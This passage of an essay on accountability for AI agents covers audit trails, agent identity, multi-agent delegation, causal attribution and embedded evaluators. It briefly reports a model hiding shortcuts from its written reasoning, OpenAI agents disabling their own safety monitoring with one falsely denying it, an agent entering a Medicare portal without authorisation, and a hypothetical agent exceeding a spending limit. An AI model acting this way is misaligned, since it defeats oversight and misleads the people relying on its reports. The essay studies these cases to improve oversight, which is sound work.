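The approval is probably the most valuable of these records because it can be traced to a person. The tool calls would show how the agent got in, which OpenAI's email already outlined. The decision to run the agent came before anything the software did, like the missing legal advice in Robodebt.

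Authority is easy to confuse with access. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) gives the example of a software-editing agent whose password determines which files it can change, but not which files the task allows it to change. Similarly, the Medicare portal would carry out instructions from an agent that nobody had authorised to give them.

An agent's identity matters most when it acts for someone else. The Singapore Consensus, an international report on AI safety research by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), includes a companion report on managing the risks of agents. It recommends giving each agent its own verifiable identifier, with credentials that cover a limited task, expire, and cannot be transferred by the agent. The agent should prove both its own identity and whom it is acting for. If it logs in as the user, its actions look like the user's, just as transactions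 inserted by Fujitsu's staff could look like a sub-postmaster's.

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its requests to websites cryptographically, so a site can confirm where they came from. A site that kept the signatures could identify the company behind a visit without waiting for an email. This doesn't work for agents whose operators don't sign their requests.

### An audit trail for language models

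Companies that build on language models already keep many technical records, but these often omit who approved a change and why. That information may be in an email, or not recorded at all. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes keeping technical records and records of these decisions in one tamper-evident log.

Their design has three layers. In the first, small programs called emitters create a record whenever something relevant happens, such as the start of a training run, the end of a test, a change to the model's instructions or the activation of a safety filter. People add three further types of record:

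- an *approval*, for example of a model's release;
- a *risk waiver*, which allows an exception to a normal safeguard for a limited time or purpose;
- an *attestation*, which is a statement that something is true, such as that the company has a licence for its data.

Each of these names the person who made the decision, their reasons, what the decision covers and any conditions.

The second layer stores the records in order and links them with a hash chain. Every record has the same core fields: its own identifier, the time, the system, who or what acted, the type of event, the model, dataset and deployment involved, further details, and the hashes. A signature is optional. An industry can add its own rules, such as requiring an approval record to come before any record of a high-risk system's deployment.

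The third layer lets an auditor check the chain and filter the records.

In one of the paper's examples, a bank's chatbot recommends a mortgage that does not suit a customer's income. Months later, a loan officer passes on the customer's complaint. The bank's investigators filter the log by deployment and date and find which version of the model was live, what instructions it had, which customers could use it, and who approved the release and any exceptions. They still have to interview staff and study the conversation to work out why the chatbot gave this customer that advice.

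Ojewale and colleagues built a small prototype that engineers can attach to a common training program with a few lines of code. When a model is in use, the prototype stores hashes of each request and answer, with an optional short preview. Storing hashes protects customers' privacy, but a hash can only confirm that a copy of a conversation is genuine. If nobody kept a copy, investigators cannot recover what the chatbot wrote.

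The paper also overstates what the chain can prove when it claims that an auditor who replays the chain can confirm that nobody has cut it short. If someone deletes the last twenty records, the remaining ones still form a valid chain, and an operator who wants to hide a recent incident would delete the latest records. To detect the deletion, the auditor needs a later hash held by someone other than the operator, which PeerReview provides by sending hashes to other computers. Ojewale and colleagues mention outside timestamping services only as an option.

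The design follows a model from its training data to its release and use, so it fits agents less well. No core field records the instruction an agent was acting under, or another agent that passed it on. A company could put both under "details", but companies might then record them in incompatible ways. The paper does not test the log with real auditors, and it calls for studies of how they would use one.

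The Singapore Consensus includes an auditability principle for agents, which requires that authorised parties be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during a task and afterwards. Developers should log the inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, including plans that the agent rejected, and let users inspect what the agent did for them. The organisation that deploys the agent should protect the log and set up alerts. Bengio and colleagues warn that logs can attract attackers because they may contain private data.

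More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the report, so the principle has wide support, but it is not binding. It also does not define who counts as an authorised party. In the Medicare case the user was inside OpenAI, so Services Australia would not have had access to a record open only to users and the company.

### When one agent instructs another

Agents increasingly hand parts of a task to other agents. Suppose a school's office manager asks the school's agent to book a coach, and that agent passes the job to a booking agent run by another company.

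| Entry | Source | Acting under | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ms Okafor | Her job | Asks for a coach for 40 people on 12 May, for at most £600 | Task accepted |
| 2 | School's agent | Entry 1 | Asks the booking agent for a coach for 40 people on 12 May | Task accepted |
| 3 | Booking agent | Entry 2 | Requests prices | Two offers, £580 and £840 |
| 4 | Booking agent | Entry 2 | Buys the £840 coach, without a right to a refund | Purchase confirmed |
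| 5 | School's agent | Entry 1 | Tells Ms Okafor that it has booked a coach | Message delivered |

A reviewer who starts with the purchase can follow the "acting under" column back from entry 4 to entry 2 and then to entry 1. The £600 limit appears in the first instruction but not the second. The booking company's log, with only entries 3 and 4, would show an agent doing what it was asked. The school's log would show a clear instruction and a booked coach, but not the price.

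The trail also shows no approval between the offers and the purchase. Shi and DiFranzo would put a checkpoint there so that a person sees the final price and conditions before the agent commits any money. A payment credential capped at £600 would have been simpler and would have blocked the purchase whatever entry 2 contained.

Keeping such a trail together is difficult when two companies each hold half. The Singapore Consensus gives the job to whoever runs the system that coordinates the agents, which here is probably the school's supplier. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a company unwilling to share its log could publish signed references to particular entries, with a few non-sensitive details. An auditor could then match the two halves without reading about the booking company's other business.

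Neither agent can answer for the extra £240. The supplier should have to explain why its agent dropped the limit, and the booking company should have to explain why its agent makes irreversible purchases without asking. Without entry 1, both companies could blame Ms Okafor for failing to set a budget.

### Whether written reasoning is an account

The trail does not show why the booking agent chose the more expensive coach. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this one might have written that a pupil could need the wheelchair lift, which only the £840 coach had. Such a note resembles the reasons an official puts on file. It also dates from the time of the decision rather than the lawsuit, which American courts value.

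A model's written reasoning may be false or incomplete, and training can make it worse. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which the company accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have greatly overestimated its improvement.

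This was one training run at one company, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. But the mechanism is plausible for any model, because penalising a model for mentioning a shortcut rewards it for leaving the shortcut out. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. Chappidi and colleagues advise similar restraint with records of how staff work.

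An agent's later explanations are no more reliable. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two cases in which OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. A log of the agent's commands, kept where the agent could not change it, would be much better evidence than the agent's own account.

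In Bovens's terms, a model's written reasoning is evidence rather than an account, because a model can produce more text in reply to a question but cannot pay a fine or lose a licence. The company that runs it can face those penalties, so the company has to explain what the agent did. A forum should compare the reasoning with the agent's tool calls before accepting it.

### Finding the step that mattered

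Even an accurate log may not show which of an agent's steps caused the outcome. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that their audit trail records the order of events, not their causes. The methods of actual causation used to analyze the Uber crash could help, but an agent's later steps are partly random and depend on its earlier ones.

Mahale studies the problem with an artificial chain of four steps, each with a value of 0 or 1. The first and third have no effect on the outcome. The second, a retrieval of information, is decided by a coin toss. The fourth, a tool call, has the same value as the retrieval nine times out of ten and the opposite value otherwise. The outcome is the average of the retrieval and the tool call.

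In the run that Mahale examines, both were 1, so the outcome was 1. An investigator can test a step by redrawing its value many times and measuring how much the average outcome changes. The size of that change depends on whether the later steps also get new random numbers or keep their original ones.

| Step | Does it affect the outcome? | Change with new random numbers | Change with the original random numbers |
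|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Irrelevant step | No | −0.50 | 0 |
| 2. Retrieval | Yes | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 3. Irrelevant step | No | −0.05 | 0 |
| 4. Tool call | Yes | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With new random numbers, the irrelevant first step looks exactly as important as the retrieval, because rerunning the chain from step 1 also repeats the retrieval's coin toss. The average outcome then falls to 0.5 whatever step 1 does. Reusing the original random numbers removes the error.

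That method can fail in the other direction, by giving a score of exactly zero to a retrieval that matters. In about one run in ten, the tool call does the opposite of the retrieval, so changing the retrieval changes the tool call the opposite way and the two effects cancel. An investigator who has the random numbers can recognise these runs, so Mahale wants those numbers in the record.

Mahale also compared two rules for identifying the most important step. Under an existing rule, it is the last step that still made a measurable difference, which was the tool call in all 60 runs. Under the other, it is the step with the largest effect, which was the retrieval in 52 of the runs when the original random numbers were used. Both answers are defensible, because the first rule identifies when the outcome became settled and the second identifies what affected it most. In the coach example, the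 first rule would identify the purchase, and the second perhaps the instruction that omitted the limit. Those steps belong to different companies, so the choice of rule could determine which company has to answer for the outcome.

The chain is far simpler than a real agent. Mahale published a plan for an experiment on a live system but had no suitable system to run it on. Real tools also make experiments harder, since nobody could rerun the Medicare breach on the live portal to see what the agent would have done differently.

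### From a record to a justification

A complete record can also describe a decision that nobody should have made. Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, separates being able to trace how a system reached its users from being able to show that the evidence at the time justified releasing it. A release is justifiable, on this definition, if it meets four conditions:

1. The software that the company released is the software it tested.
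2. The model version, instructions, tools and other settings that affect behaviour are also the ones it tested.
3. The test results come from that exact combination and not an earlier one.
4. Someone entitled to approve the release approved that combination, after seeing the evidence.

Suppose a company tests an agent on Monday, rewrites its instructions on Tuesday and releases it on Wednesday. The release meets the first condition because the code has not changed. It fails the second and third because the agent tested on Monday behaved differently. In the case that prompted the study, an automated check approved a release even though the field identifying what had been tested was empty in all fourteen test records.

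Azarang examined the public documentation of 47 platforms that companies use to build and release software, including 27 for running models and agents. By default, none recorded a single hash covering the model version, instructions, tools and settings. Of the 27, 16 gave each combination a version number, but a live system can refer to that version by a label, which someone can later move to a different version.

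A second study looked at 30 public software projects. Fifteen used tools that certify which software a test or build relates to. Seven of these published only source code in their releases, so outsiders could not check the certificates there. Of the seven that Azarang could measure, five did everything they had declared. These counts are less certain than they look, because two rounds of grading the projects agreed on only 23 and 19 of 30 cases. The platform survey is also limited, because it covers only what companies document.

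Azarang's conditions are stricter than most logging rules because they can block a release. But they require only that an approval exists, covers the right system and came after the evidence. A manager who clicks "approve" without reading the results would satisfy them, so someone still has to ask her why she thought the results were good enough.

Shi and DiFranzo follow Bovens in treating accountability as a procedure, and write that a log may be evidence within it but "is not the procedure itself". They trace an agent's action through seven stages: permission, the action, the trace it leaves, a checkpoint, validation, recovery and contestation, in which an affected person can challenge the action and have someone review it.

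They then coded 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers, for how clearly each described these and related functions.

| Function | Documents that clearly described it, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| Tools the agent can use | 40 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 |
| A checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 |
| An independent check of the result | 4 |
| Recovery or reversal | 2 |
| A way to contest the action | 1 |

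Only one document described a clear way to contest an action, and it was about AI design in general, not agents. A research paper on how well an agent books flights has little reason to describe an appeals process, which may explain some of the imbalance. Many documents also mentioned checkpoints or recovery, but in too little detail to count. Shi and DiFranzo chose the documents for their technical detail, and one person did most of the coding, with no independent estimate of its reliability. The study covers only what the public can read about agents, and companies may have controls they do not publish.

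Even so, it identifies people whom most logging proposals overlook. Services Australia and the Philadelphia police had not asked an agent to do anything. Someone in their position needs to know that an agent acted, which organisation is responsible, and how to get the result corrected, and even a perfect log in the company's own files does not give them this information.

### Evaluators inside the companies

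One way to give outsiders access to those files is to have them work inside the company. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced such arrangements in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares evaluators from the nonprofit METR to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with four organisations.

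| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they may see | Much of what an employee can | What falls within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| What they may publish | Their own reports, which Anthropic cannot veto | Their own reports |
| What the company may withhold or delay | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

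Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 20 October, shows what reviewers can learn from access to unpublished material. It examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

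The evaluators can therefore ask questions and publish a judgement, which covers much of what Bovens requires of a forum. But bank examiners can bring consequences that the evaluators cannot, because examiners work for a regulator that can penalise the bank. The bank also cannot refuse to have them, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. The strongest thing METR can do is publish criticism.

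Australia's planned regulator would change this for companies that want to operate there. It could penalise companies that refuse to let the government's AI Safety Institute independently check their models. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked where the people able to do these checks will come from.
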